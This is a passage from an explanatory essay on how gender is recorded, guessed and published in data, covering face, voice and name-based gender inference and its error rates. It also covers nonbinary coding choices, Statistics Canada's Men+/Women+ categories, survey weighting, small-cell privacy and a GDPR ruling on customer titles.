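2. Gender recognition software assigns a gender from outside without asking, regardless of how many classes it has or who is in its training data.
3. So a trans-inclusive version of such software is a contradiction in terms.

Keyes argues that errors which fall mainly on one group are discrimination, especially when the same people are already treated as exceptions almost everywhere else. This is a response to the objection that every system makes mistakes and that trans people are a small group. It is a strong response when the software's output has consequences, as in one proposal to alert a guard when software detects the "wrong" gender entering a bathroom. Adding a third gender class would hardly help there, because a nonbinary person whom the software recognised correctly would still have no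 bathroom designated for them, and would have lost the choice of whether to tell anyone they are nonbinary.

The argument starts from the principle of first-person authority. People who think that "man" and "woman" name sexes need not accept that principle, but they have a different reason to distrust the software, because it misreads sex too. The argument also doesn't rule out every use of a label that claims only to record how someone looks. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, use the labels only to study groups and don't tell any individual what gender they are. But "nonbinary" names an identity, so it isn't a useful class for labels of appearance. If a researcher needs a third value, "androgynous" or "unclear" would be more accurate.

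### Recordings of speech

Labels in speech research are similarly vague. In *Beyond the Binary*, Sanchez, Ross and Markl (2024) reviewed 107 papers on speech and gender from a leading conference between 2013 and 2023. Of these, 86 percent treated gender as binary and 74 percent never defined it. In some datasets, listeners or software had guessed the speakers' gender, but most of the papers did not mention perceived gender.

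The best-known speech datasets now use self-reported gender labels, but few of their speakers are trans or nonbinary. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited six collections that developers use to build or test speech software. All six had self-reported labels, and trans and nonbinary people made up between 0 and 1.4 percent of the speakers in each.

| Dataset | Speakers | Gender options | Trans or nonbinary speakers |
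|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 94,911 | Four, including "transgender" and "non-binary" | 0% |
| Casual Conversations v2 | about 5,567 | Five, including "transgender man", "transgender woman" and "non-binary" | 1.44% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Two in the published data | 0% |
| Edinburgh accents corpus | 122 | Free text | 0.82% |
| English dialects corpus | 120 | Two | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Two | 0% |

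Anyone with a microphone can contribute to Common Voice, yet the audit found nobody who had chosen "transgender" or "non-binary". If one contributor in a thousand were trans or nonbinary, there would be about 95. People may not want to attach that information to a public recording of their voice. The options also present "transgender" as an alternative to "male" and "female", so some trans contributors may have picked one of those. The way the project stores its answers may also partly explain the zero. Researchers who used an earlier version found between 8 and 86 speakers per language under "other".

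Fairspeech's creators recorded some nonbinary speakers but removed their recordings because they considered the number too small and feared skewed results. Deleting the recordings prevents anyone else from combining them with other data, although leaving such a small group out of a comparison can be sensible.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Naming the field "perceived gender"

The easiest remedy is an accurate heading, which Sanchez and colleagues recommend whenever a label comes from a listener or a model. Clarifai went further in 2019 by calling its field "gender appearance" and its values "masculine" and "feminine", which describe how a person looks without classing them as a man or a woman. A useful description would also specify who or what assigned the label, the images or audio used, the options available and how often different judgements agreed.

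Changing a column's heading doesn't correct its labels, and the new heading can easily get lost when someone copies the column. Girrbach and colleagues warn that labelling on this scale may turn passing human biases into what looks like objective truth for later AI systems. They release their labels only on request, to people who acknowledge the ethical limits. This offers some protection, but how much depends on what those people do with the labels.

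#### Asking people, with their consent

Self-report is the only remedy that can produce labels of gender identity. Meta paid the participants in Casual Conversations v2 and let them choose their own category. Sony's FHIBE, a set of photographs for testing image software, also relies on participants' consent and self-reports.

This approach costs much more per person, so the datasets are smaller. Common Voice has 17 times as many speakers as Casual Conversations v2. The 1.44 percent in Casual Conversations v2 is about 80 people across three categories, too few for precise comparisons. Consent also tends to come with conditions. For example, developers may use Casual Conversations v2 to evaluate speech models but not to train them.

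Collecting more labelled recordings of trans people also creates a risk, since someone could use them to build software that identifies trans people by voice. One corpus of 14 gender-expansive speakers is therefore available only after a meeting about what the applicant intends to do. This gives the participants more control, but it means the corpus can't be completely open.

#### Letting people correct the software

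People can correct each other in conversation, and Quaresmini and Zanotti want software to allow the same. Their program shows users its guess about their gender and asks for a correction. If the user types "man", "woman" or "non-binary", that answer replaces the guess. If the user does nothing for five seconds, the program treats the guess as confirmed.

Someone who looks away for five seconds confirms the label without knowing it. In the published procedure, the system also reverts to its original guess when an answer isn't on its list, so an agender person who types "agender" would still be labeled a man or a woman, although the researchers say the list can grow. Because they train the classifier on binary data, it initially mislabels every nonbinary person, and each of them must correct it.

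Quaresmini and Zanotti themselves raise the objection that software could ask people their gender instead of guessing it. They see their proposal as a modest improvement to software that companies will keep using anyway. But anyone who is present to correct a guess could be asked instead, which would take less effort and would not begin with a possible insult. When the person is absent, as with photos taken from the web, nobody can correct the guess.

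They also accept that no one should use the software to decide who gets a service or benefit, partly because people could then lie to gain an advantage. Their example is Roxanne Tickle, an Australian trans woman. By their account, a women-only app's software accepted her as a woman, but a person who later reviewed her photo removed her from the app. Under this rule, the app could not use such software at all. The remaining uses include sending shoppers to the men's or women's section of an online shop, which two buttons could do just as well.

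#### Recording no label

Keyes recommends measuring whatever gender was supposed to stand for instead of building gender recognition at all. An advertiser who wants to know what people will buy can look at their past purchases. This avoids misgendering, costs little and suits most commercial uses, in which gender was only a rough proxy.

Giving up gender labels is a greater loss for research on discrimination. Buolamwini and Gebru had to decide which politicians in their test were women before they could find that software misclassified a third of the darker-skinned women. They could rely on names, titles and official photos. Nobody has that information for most photographs and recordings, so a researcher checking for bias must either find people willing to describe themselves or work with guesses.

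## Using guessed gender to measure discrimination

To find out whether an organisation treats women worse than men, an auditor needs to know each person's gender, which often hasn't been recorded. US law limits what lenders may ask applicants about race and sex, databases of academic articles list authors' names but not their genders, and many people would rather not tell a large company their gender. Auditors therefore guess gender from names or photographs. These guesses can expose discrimination that would otherwise go unnoticed, but they also misgender some of the people the audit covers.

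Dong and Wang conclude that guessing gender always does some wrong, but that it can still measure certain kinds of sexism correctly, and that the benefit sometimes justifies the wrong.

### Authority over the person and accuracy about the group

Gender imputation is gender prediction used only to describe groups. *Much Ado About Gender* (Pinney, Raj and colleagues, 2023) describes software in KFC restaurants in Beijing that guessed customers' age and gender from their faces and recommended meals to match. According to a press release, a man in his early twenties would get a crispy chicken burger and a woman in her fifties would get porridge. This wasn't imputation, because the software acted on its guess about each customer. An auditor would be using imputation if they ran the same software on camera footage to see whether staff kept women waiting longer than men, and reported only averages.

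One of the two questions Dong and Wang ask about any guess of someone's gender is whether it is legitimate, meaning whether it deserves authority over the person. They call a guess illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, including how others recognise them. In their view, every guess does this to some degree, even a correct one, partly because it reinforces the norms it relies on, such as which names or hairstyles belong to women. They still allow an illegitimate guess if its purpose warrants it and it goes no further than that purpose requires.

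The other question is validity, or whether the guesses measure the disparity the auditor cares about. A valid measure uses the right aspect of gender and agrees with other good measures, such as results from self-reported data. The table gives the examples from their appendix, all about employment.

| | Valid | Invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | Self-reported identity, to measure differences in pay | Self-reported identity, to measure discrimination by online recruiters |
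| Illegitimate | Perceived gender guessed from online photos, to measure discrimination by online recruiters | The same guesses, to measure differences in pay |

The judgments in the right-hand column are too harsh. Identity and perceived gender match for most people, so a study using either one would measure most of a large gap in pay or hiring. How valid the study is depends on how many labels are wrong and whose they are.

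Arguments about legitimacy will persuade fewer people than arguments about validity. Legitimacy rests on people's authority over their own gender, which those who put sex first can reject. Dong and Wang also say they want a standard that can rule out practices most people accept. Validity matters to both sides because neither gains from a wrong estimate.

### Two kinds of sexism

Dong and Wang borrow a distinction from the trans writer Julia Serano. *Traditional sexism* ranks masculinity above femininity and targets women and feminine people. *Oppositional sexism* targets people who depart from gender norms, and includes homophobia and transphobia. A trans woman may face both at once, which Serano calls trans-misogyny. Serano writes that people dismiss her both for failing to live up to norms and "for expressing my own femaleness and femininity".

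The argument for imputation runs roughly as follows:

1. Much traditional sexism depends on how others perceive someone. A man who harasses women in the street will also harass a nonbinary person he takes for a woman.
2. An outsider's guess can capture perceived gender, although it cannot capture identity.
3. So guessed labels can validly measure some traditional sexism.
4. Oppositional sexism depends on who departs from gender norms, which a guess of M or F does not show.
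5. So guessed labels are unsuitable for measuring it.

The first half is convincing for street harassment, job interviews and CV screening. It is weaker for pay, because several causes of a pay gap do not depend on anyone's impression of a worker's gender.

The second half describes ordinary audits well. Suppose an employer rejects a trans woman because he realises she is trans. The audit counts a rejected woman if the software labels her F and a rejected man if it labels her M. Either way, it doesn't record why he rejected her. But this limit comes from having only two labels, not from guessing. Dong and Wang concede that software able to recognise visible departures from gender norms could measure some oppositional sexism. Researchers can also combine guesses with people's own answers. *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition* (Lockhart, King and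 Munsch, 2023) mentions a study in which the sociologist Danya Lagos compared the gender inferred from people's voices with the gender they reported, and used the mismatches to study how misgendering relates to health.

### Image generators, films and names

The audit of an image generator is the easiest of Dong and Wang's three case studies. An auditor might ask the generator for a hundred pictures of doctors and count how many look like men. Guessing the doctors' gender cannot misgender them, because they do not exist and the only gender they have is the one viewers perceive. Legitimacy and validity are about as good as they can be, although counting "men" by their appearance still reinforces ideas about how men look.

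Some researchers use face-reading software to compare how long men and women appear on screen in films. This case is harder because the actors are real people whom the software can misgender, and because viewers also judge a character's gender by voice and by how others address the character. One such study added an "androgynous" label, but used it both for shots containing several genders and for cases where the software was unsure. Dong and Wang think it would probably be more valid to identify the actors and look up their biographies or the descriptions of their characters. That would require facial recognition, which has its own ethical problems, although the actors are already named in the credits.

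Guessing from names is the most common of the three methods and the hardest to judge. It takes little effort and works on millions of records, but it labels real people, who usually don't know about the label and cannot correct it. Whether the method can be valid depends partly on arithmetic.

### How wrong labels shrink a gap

Suppose men average *m* on some outcome, such as pay, and women average *w*. Of the people a tool labels women, a share *p* are women. Of those it labels men, a share *q* are men. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to the outcome, so that the women it mislabels earn the same on average as other women, and likewise for men. Then:

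- The people labelled men average *qm* + (1 − *q*)*w*.
- The people labelled women average *pw* + (1 − *p*)*m*.
- The observed gap is the difference, (*p* + *q* − 1)(*m* − *w*).

If *p* and *q* are both 0.95, a true gap of 10 appears as 9. If both are 0.75, it appears as 5. If both are 0.5, the labels are no better than coin tosses and the gap disappears. An auditor who knows *p* and *q* can recover the true gap by dividing the observed gap by (*p* + *q* − 1).

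*p* and *q* are easy to confuse with the shares of women and men whom the tool labels correctly. Suppose a tool labels 95 percent of each correctly, and an auditor uses it on 1,000 engineers, of whom 100 are women. It will label 140 people as women, of whom 95 are women and 45 are men. So *p* is only 0.68, *q* is 0.99, and a true gap of 10 appears as 6.7. The tool also labels 14 percent of the engineers as women, when only 10 percent are. The same tool would shrink the gap much less in a workplace with equal numbers of men and women, so an auditor who compared the two workplaces could wrongly conclude that the engineers had the smaller gap.

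### When errors follow the outcome

The formula fails if the mislabelled people differ from the rest of their group. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example about race. A bank approves every loan application from a rich neighbourhood and none from a poor one. The rich neighbourhood is home to 70 of the 100 applicants from the advantaged group and 30 of the 100 from the disadvantaged group, so the true gap in approvals is 40 percentage points.

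An auditor who guesses race from neighbourhood will label everyone in the rich neighbourhood as advantaged and everyone in the poor one as disadvantaged. The observed gap is then 100 points, although the formula would have predicted 16, since 70 percent of the labels in each group are right. The guesses exaggerate the gap because they are based on neighbourhood, which also decided the loans.

A tool that guessed gender from job titles would distort estimates of a pay gap, because it would tend to count well-paid women engineers as men and badly paid male carers as women. Guessing from names is less likely to cause this error, but names also carry information about nationality, ethnicity and age, any of which may be related to the outcome.

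### How name-based tools perform

Most of these tools look up a name in a reference list. If 77 percent of the people called Leslie on the list are women, the tool labels every Leslie a woman and gets the other 23 percent wrong. The share of Leslies who are women also depends on the group. Women make up 83 percent of the American Sociological Association's section on sex and gender but 33 percent of its section on mathematical sociology, so a Leslie in the first is more likely to be a woman than a Leslie in the second.

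Lockhart and colleagues compared the gender labels from four tools with the self-reported genders of 19,924 authors in sociology, economics and communication. The table shows error rates for genderize.io, the most popular tool, among the people it labelled.

| Group | Wrong label |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 4.6% |
| Chinese men | 13% |
| Chinese women | 43% |
| Trans people | 57% |
| Nonbinary people | 100% |

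The tool mislabelled women 3.5 times as often as men. Only 14 percent of the invited authors took part, so the overall rate may not hold for all authors in these fields. But who chose to answer is unlikely to explain differences as large as those in the table.

The tool's high error rate for trans people mostly reflects its lack of a third label. Nonbinary people made up 92 percent of the trans people it mislabelled. The published percentages imply that it mislabelled only about four of the roughly 46 trans respondents who were not nonbinary, perhaps because many had chosen names that suit their gender. The group is small, but name-based tools may mislabel trans men and women less often than the photo software that mislabelled three in ten pictures tagged #transman.

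Many of the errors for Chinese authors occur because English-language databases drop the characters and tones that distinguish Mandarin names, a loss that no software can undo. For example, a masculine name and a feminine name both become "Zhang Wei". Spanish names usually keep their gendered endings, and the tool did much better on Hispanic authors.

#### Newer tools

Language models haven't solved the problem. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) tested several tools on 10,000 Chinese given names written in Latin letters. Half were chosen because they are common among both men and women. The table shows how often each tool labeled a name and how often that label matched the gender of most people with the name.

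| Tool | Names labelled | Labels matching the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Genderize.io | 79% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% | 85% |

The two language models look more accurate largely because they left the harder names unlabelled. Haiku and genderize.io did equally well on the names they both labelled, although Gemini kept a lead of seven points. Haiku and Gemini are small models from 2025, but even a stronger model that always chose the majority gender for a name would be right about only 80 percent of the people with these names. By contrast, in a mostly Western sample of political scientists, every tool matched a human coder's judgement for at least 97 percent of the authors it labelled.

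Researchers often try to improve their labels by keeping only the high-confidence ones. *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three tools, found that this reduces errors among the people who remain but removes many others, especially people from Asian countries. The loss matters if the people removed differ from those who remain. Pipal and colleagues found such a difference when studying race labels. White voters in their North Carolina sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but the gap was more than ten years when measured with Haiku's labels. Most of the error arose because the Black voters Haiku left unlabeled tended to be older than those it labeled. Something similar could happen with gender if, for instance, a tool fails to classify young women's names more often than older women's.

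### What this does to studies of authorship

Suppose half the authors in a field are Chinese and half of each nationality are women. A tool labels everyone. It makes errors about Chinese authors at the rates Lockhart and colleagues found, and none about the others. Three things then go wrong:

- *The count of women.* The tool finds that 35 percent of the Chinese authors are women when the true share is 50 percent. If the field had no Chinese authors a decade ago, women's share of all authors would seem to have fallen from 50 to 42.5 percent, although it never changed.
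- *Comparisons between countries.* A gap of 10 between men and women among the Chinese authors would appear as 4.8, while the same gap among the others would appear in full. A reader might conclude that Chinese science is fairer to women.
- *The overall gap.* If Chinese authors publish 20 papers each and the others 10, regardless of gender, the people labelled men will average 15.7 papers and those labelled women 14.1. The tool has created a gap where none exists, because it moved many productive Chinese women into the men's column.

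Real studies may do better than this, since many leave out ambiguous names or check their results with a second tool. *The Legibility Gap* (2026), a study of authorship, uses four tools and treats their agreement as evidence that its findings do not depend on one method. It also warns about names that cross cultures. Agreement is weaker evidence for those names, because every tool is given the same "Zhang Wei". Disagreement between tools is more informative. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), two tools disagreed on 13 percent of Persian names but only 3 percent of English ones. The names came from an AI model rather than real people, but the contrast shows that judging a tool by its performance on English names alone would be misleading.

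### Whether probabilities help

Dong and Wang recommend using a tool's probabilities instead of labeling each name M or F. Someone named Leslie would then count as 0.77 woman and 0.23 man. This also appeals to people who dislike assigning a gender to anyone. Whether it improves the estimate of a gender gap depends on how the gap arises.

Suppose there are only two names, equally common. Women make up 95 percent of the people with one and men make up 95 percent of the people with the other. In the first row of the table, men earn 10 more than women whatever their names. In the second, employers see only the name and pay 10 more to anyone with the masculine one.

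| What determines pay | True gap between men and women | Gap from M/F labels | Gap from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's gender | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |
| The name alone | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Using probabilities gives exactly the right answer in the second row but does worse than plain labels in the first. This fits a general proof by Chen and colleagues that, in a large sample, the method is unbiased if people with the same name have the same average outcome regardless of group. If men do better than women who share their name, the method understates the gap.

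Pipal and colleagues saw the same problem in real data on race. White voters in their sample were 53 points less likely than Black voters to be registered as Democrats. Estimates based on guessed race labels understated this gap by 36 to 65 percent, depending on the tool, and estimates based on probabilities understated it by 58 to 81 percent. A newer method, which models the outcome and the person's race together, came within 3 points of the actual gap. No one has validated such a method for gender.

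The recommendation is therefore good advice for an audit of employers who see little more than a name, but poor advice for most studies of pay or promotion. In the second row, the M/F labels also give the exact effect of having a masculine name, which is what an auditor of name-based discrimination wants to know.

### Is any guess acceptable?

Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues (2024), in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws*, oppose inferring real people's gender from their names, for example to report how many authors are women. They accept research on what software or people associate with a name, and they tolerate tests that use invented people. One of their reasons is that nobody can know the error rate without asking the people concerned, and an error rate from one population may not hold in another. Another is that the mistakes fall mostly on trans people and people with non-Western names,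 which they call "not acceptable collateral damage", even for research meant to promote fairness.

Other researchers say they have no choice but to guess. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* accepts that asking people is more accurate and more ethical, but calls automated guesses "unavoidable" in large historical studies of publications. *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* likewise argues that self-reports are not feasible at its scale, and publishes only figures for whole groups. But guessing is unavoidable only if the study has to be done. Lockhart and colleagues point out that researchers seldom guess people's sexuality or disabilities from their names, however useful the information would be, and do without it instead.

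Dong and Wang's better reply is that leaving discrimination undetected also harms people, including trans people who suffer misogyny. They worry that dismissing all guesses as invalid would help organisations that do not want to be audited. They cite the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which used guessed race to look for discrimination in car loans. Companies and politicians who wanted to weaken the regulator attacked its statistics.

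That example also supports the critics. The method contributed to a $98 million fine against one lender, and Chen and colleagues cite findings that it tends to overstate disparities. They found the same tendency when they guessed race from location in 17 million mortgage applications. The regulator may have been right that discrimination occurred, but an exaggerated figure is unfair to the lender and makes such audits easier for opponents to attack.

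A complete ban on guessing gender is hard to defend for an audit that measures how people react to names, keeps the guesses private and could lead to a remedy. The harm to any one person is probably slight, and the guess is about how others perceive a name, which an outsider can judge. Gautam and colleagues have a stronger case against studies that count women by nationality or publish a gender beside each author's name.

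### Can anyone meet the conditions?

Dong and Wang would allow imputation only if it brings a benefit that no other reasonable method can and the auditor minimizes the harm. The auditor should also define gender narrowly, choose suitable evidence and report results only for groups.

Many projects do not meet the requirement that there be no alternative to guessing gender. Pinney and colleagues reviewed 598 papers on search engines and recommendation systems, of which 73 used a gender variable. Of the 20 that audited a system's behaviour, 12 used self-reported gender and only 3 used inferred gender. Self-reports may be possible even where the law restricts collecting them. Chen and colleagues note that US lenders may ask applicants to volunteer their race, provided that the answer is used only to check compliance and does not affect the application. To test recruiters, researchers can send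 out invented CVs that differ only in the name, which misgenders no applicant.

A benefit is harder to guarantee. Dong and Wang say that even a valid measurement may not be a benefit if nobody acts on it. A regulator or an employer can commit in advance to act on the result, but an academic can usually only hope that somebody else will.

An auditor of CV screening could easily define what is measured as "the gender that recruiters perceive from a written name" instead of "gender", and could ask recruiters to label the names. Their labels would be better evidence of perceived gender than a list of American baby names. It is harder to keep the narrow definition attached to the result, which a newspaper may later report as a fact about men and women.

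To learn *p* and *q*, the auditor has to ask some of the people in the dataset for their gender, and if enough of them answer, the auditor may not need the guesses. A survey of 500 women and 500 men can estimate a difference in acceptance rates to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to detect a gap of 10 points but not one of 3. Guessing gender therefore adds most when the gap is small and the full dataset is very large. But unequal errors can easily create or hide a small gap, so the auditor has to check the labels separately for each large ethnic or national group. An auditor who only wants to know how recruiters perceive names doesn't have to ask people their gender, because the recruiters' own labels are then the right standard.

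Auditors have the least control over what others do with their tools. In a statement on adverse impacts, Dong and Wang list three fears: that people will use their argument to excuse harmful predictions, that it will draw attention away from gender identity, and that even justified audits will do unnecessary harm. They tried to limit the first by confining the argument to measuring discrimination. But a program written for that purpose can be used for others. They note that a method developed to study racial disparities in health care can also be used to target advertisements at individuals. An auditor can reduce the risk by keeping the labels private, deleting them after the analysis, and using an existing tool instead of releasing a new one.

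## Coding, releasing and correcting gender data

When an analyst codes the answers to a gender question, the hardest decision is how to handle the few people who said they were neither men nor women. The analyst can keep them as a separate group, drop them, merge them with another group, or divide them between men and women.

Suppose a survey of 1,000 students includes 480 men, 480 women and 40 nonbinary people. Fifteen percent of the men, 20 percent of the women and 40 percent of the nonbinary students have skipped meals to save money. The table shows what a reader would learn under each coding.

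| Coding of nonbinary students | Men | Women | Nonbinary | Gap between men and women | All students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept apart | 15% | 20% | 40% | 5 points | 18.4% |
| Dropped | 15% | 20% | No figure | 5 points | 17.5% |
| Merged with women | 15% | 21.5% | No figure | 6.5 points | 18.4% |
| Divided evenly at random | 16% | 20.8% | No figure | 4.8 points | 18.4% |

Only keeping the groups separate shows that nonbinary students skip meals most often, although with 40 of them the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. Dropping nonbinary students doesn't change the gap between men and women, but it makes hunger look rarer than it is. It also discards answers that people took the time to give.

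*He, she, they* (Kennedy, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) gives a rationale for merging nonbinary people with women. If an outcome depends on how society treats people, nonbinary people may resemble women more than men, because neither group gets the advantages of being seen as masculine. This is a guess about how others perceive nonbinary people, and it will be wrong for those whom strangers take for men. An analyst who merges the groups should at least label the combined category "not men". Otherwise readers will attribute to women some hardship that nonbinary people reported.

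Randomly assigning nonbinary people to the men's and women's groups slightly shrinks the gap between those groups. If nonbinary people make up a share *s* of the sample and are assigned in proportion to the sizes of the two groups, a gap of (*m* − *w*) becomes (1 − *s*)(*m* − *w*) on average, where *m* and *w* are the original results for men and women. A 5-point gap shrinks to 4.8 points if 4 percent of the sample is nonbinary, and to 4.99 points if the share is 0.14 percent, as in Canada's census.

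### Statistics Canada's men+ and women+

Statistics Canada randomly divides nonbinary people between two gender categories in most of its published figures. Its 2021 census asked about both sex at birth and gender, and counted 41,355 nonbinary people aged 15 and over, according to slides by Girard and Ménard (2024), who work there. The office publishes separate figures for nonbinary people only for large areas. For smaller areas, it uses "Men+", which contains trans and cisgender men and some nonbinary people, and "Women+", which contains trans and cisgender women and the remaining nonbinary people.

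Girard and Ménard (2025), in *A Safe and Inclusive Approach to Disseminating Statistical Information*, explain the draw with an invented region of 40 men, 75 women and three nonbinary people. Men make up 40 of the 115 men and women, so each nonbinary person has a 34.8 percent chance of being placed in Men+. In their example draw, two of the three were placed there.

Staff can use a statistical model instead of these simple proportions, but the model must not include people's sex at birth. Girard and Ménard acknowledge that including it would make statistical sense, but they consider it more prudent and respectful to leave it out. Random assignment also prevents tables from revealing sex at birth. If every nonbinary person recorded as female at birth were placed in Women+, anyone who recognised a nonbinary neighbour in a table could learn that neighbour's sex at birth.

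However, Men+ and Women+ measure neither sex nor gender identity exactly. An analyst can't use them to work out who could become pregnant, for instance. Statistics Canada still uses sex at birth for fertility rates, but it uses gender by default for most other purposes. Girard and Ménard do not consider comparability with older data, or the mere existence of a biological factor, sufficient reason to use sex at birth instead. Sullivan, whose review for the UK government prioritized sex, would disagree on both points.

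Whether the draw misgenders anyone depends on the label. "Men+" comes with a note that the category includes some nonbinary people, so the label is true of everyone in it. But Statistics Canada advises its writers to use plain "men" and "women" in running text because that is easier to read. When a sentence then says that 28.3 percent of immigrant women with foreign degrees are overqualified for their jobs, against 23.1 percent of men, those figures include a few people who are neither men nor women. Some nonbinary people may object to any draw, but their original answers are not lost, because the office's internal file keeps all three categories.

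Imputation fills in answers that people left blank, whereas random recoding changes valid answers from nonbinary people, which the office does only to protect confidentiality. Staff impute first, with "nonbinary" among the possible values, and then randomly recode nonbinary people as men or women. If they recoded first, the data would contain no nonbinary answers on which to base the imputation, and everyone who had skipped the question would be recorded as a man or a woman.

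Girard and Ménard also want surveys to offer "nonbinary" even when the published tables will have only two categories. They think this treats respondents better and means fewer of them skip the question. It also lets a later analyst combine several surveys, which a binary question would permanently prevent.

### Weighting to a population known only by sex

Survey samples rarely match the population they describe. Women have traditionally answered polls more often than men, for example, so pollsters give each woman's answer slightly less weight and each man's slightly more. This requires knowing each group's size in the population. The US census counts people by sex, as male or female, so a survey that records men, women and nonbinary people has three groups to weight but only two population totals to use.

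Suppose a survey of 1,000 people includes 600 women, 390 men and 10 nonbinary people, and the census shows equal numbers of males and females. If the analyst codes the nonbinary people as female, the sample has 610 females instead of the 500 needed to match the census, so each person coded as female gets a weight of 500/610, or 0.82. The table shows how much this weight changes with the analyst's coding choice.

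| Treatment of the nonbinary respondents | Weight of each one's answers |
|---|---|
| Code them as female | 0.82 |
| Code them as male | 1.25 |
| Remove them | 0 |
| Assume they are 0.5 percent of the population | 0.5 |
| Assume they are 1 percent | 1 |
| Assume they are 2 percent | 2 |

The methods in the last three rows keep each respondent's answer and change the population totals instead, moving a few people from "male" and "female" into a third group. Kennedy and colleagues find this easier to defend because, they argue, assigning a sex to someone who has just declined both options looks like misgendering, even if the analyst only means to predict which box that person would tick on a census form. Changing a total of several million people does not assign a label to any individual. In small populations, however, a total may consist of one man in one age group, and splitting it amounts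 to guessing his gender.

The researchers tested seven methods on simulated populations. Models that predicted the missing sex or gender gave unbiased averages for the whole population, but they need another survey that recorded both sex and gender. Assuming a fixed nonbinary share worked well if nonbinary people were equally likely to tick either census box, and less well if they all ticked the same one. Predicting respondents' sex with a model and then taking weighted averages for each sex could give badly biased results.

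The simulation probably exaggerates how much the choice matters in practice. It made nonbinary people 2 percent of the population, about fourteen times their share in Canada's census, and gave men and women very different outcomes. The choice made almost no difference in real data from the Poverty Tracker, a survey of hardship in New York City. The 2020 sample that Kennedy and colleagues analysed had 833 women, 652 men and 7 people of another gender. The estimated poverty rate was 23.55 percent with the seven included and 23.65 percent without them, and the standard error was 1.72 points either way.

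The team could not decide from the numbers alone, so it kept the seven nonbinary participants on ethical grounds. It had considered grouping them with women but decided against it. Keeping them also let the team make an estimate for nonbinary New Yorkers, which it withheld from publication for privacy but thought useful for internal planning. With seven people, one different answer changes the estimate by about 14 percentage points, so it could hardly guide a policy. The team also had to assume that nonbinary people's share of the city equalled their share of the sample. That is reasonable when no better figure exists, but it means the weights can't correct for nonbinary people being more or less willing than others to take part.

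Asking respondents for both sex and gender removes most of the problem of weighting survey data to the US census, because analysts can then weight by sex and report results by gender. The match with the census is still imperfect because its question doesn't define "sex".

### How few people a table can describe

A label can expose someone even if the dataset contains no names. At the 0.54 percent rate in the 2021 census of England and Wales, a town of 20,000 adults would have about 108 trans people, and a workplace of 500 would have two or three.

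The town's total is safe to publish, but tables that break it down further soon become unsafe. If a council divides the 108 people by seven age groups and five kinds of employment, the 35 cells will hold about three people each on average, and many will hold one or none. A neighbour who knows that one trans woman in her sixties lives nearby could look up in the table whether she has a job.

In a workplace survey, even totals can reveal individual answers. If a staff survey reports that all three trans employees have considered resigning because of harassment, their manager learns this about each of them. If there are only two trans employees, each can subtract their own answer from the total to learn the other's. Mistakes in the data can also cause harm, since colleagues may wrongly conclude that a cisgender person who ticked the wrong box is trans.

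Datasets that record both sex at birth and gender identity need extra care, because any row where the two differ reveals that the person is trans. Sullivan similarly argues that collecting both sex and "legal sex" would risk identifying people who hold a Gender Recognition Certificate.

#### Suppression

The usual remedy is to leave out small numbers, but readers can often recover them by subtraction. If an employer hides the number of nonbinary staff but publishes 243 men, 254 women and a total of 500, the hidden number is 3. The employer must therefore also hide another figure, such as the number of men. Statisticians call this residual suppression, and it withholds information about people who were not at risk of being identified.

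Statistics Canada's random division avoids the problem. The employer could publish 245 Men+ and 255 Women+, which add up to 500 and leave no remainder. But if another table gave the true number of men, 243, a reader could work out that two nonbinary people had been counted in Men+. Analysts who use the agency's detailed files may therefore publish results with either the two-category or the three-category variable, but not both, and may not create their own two-category version.

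#### Pooling several years

Combining several years of survey data gives a larger sample of trans people. A survey of 20,000 people a year might include 100 trans people, enough to estimate a figure near 50 percent to within about 10 points. Five years together would include 500 and reduce the margin to about 4 points. The combined figure can't show change within those years, and the question must have stayed the same throughout. Pooling doesn't help in a workplace with three trans employees, because five years of staff surveys would mostly count the same three people five times.

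#### Restricted access

An organisation can also keep the detail and limit who sees it. Girard and Ménard describe this with the "Five Safes", a framework that considers the people, the project, the setting, the data and the outputs. A file that anyone can download can be protected only by changing the data. In its research centres, Statistics Canada lets authorised analysts work with nearly complete files and controls what they may publish.

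Restricted access suits data on trans people because the details that make the data useful are often the ones that identify someone. But it shuts out journalists, small charities and many of the people in the data. Girard and Ménard report that some users find their rules too strict, while others want more restraint. Girard and Ménard expect to relax the rules in time, as the office did with figures on same-sex couples.

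### What the documentation must state

Someone who receives a column of Ms and Fs can't judge it without knowing its history. Sullivan found that official publications rarely make clear how they define sex. Some of them show only males and females although the questionnaire also offered "other", so readers cannot tell what became of the people who ticked it. The remedy is a short note that travels with the file and covers:

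- which attribute the field records, such as sex recorded at birth or perceived gender
- the exact question, its answer options and any instructions to the respondent or interviewer
- who or what supplied the value, and when
- how analysts treated blanks, written answers and nonbinary people
- which population totals they used for weighting, and any shares they assumed
- what has changed since the first release, with dates and reasons

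The notes for a random recoding should explain the method but not give the starting number ("seed") of the random draw, because anyone with the seed and the original file could repeat the draw and work out which category each person was assigned to.

Sullivan and Statistics Canada want opposite defaults, but both insist on documentation. Girard and Ménard say their documentation, a 17-page guide with a list of common questions and a decision tree, won over colleagues who might otherwise have ignored the new categories.

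### The EU ruling on titles

In Europe, an organisation may also have a legal duty to correct gender data or not to collect it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and limited to what is necessary for its purpose. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied both requirements to gender data.

The French association Mousse complained that SNCF Connect, which sells train tickets online, made every customer choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". The company used the title to address customers in its messages. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a contract to carry someone by train doesn't depend on knowing their title, since the company could use a greeting that suits everybody, according to its press release *GDPR and rail transport* (2025).

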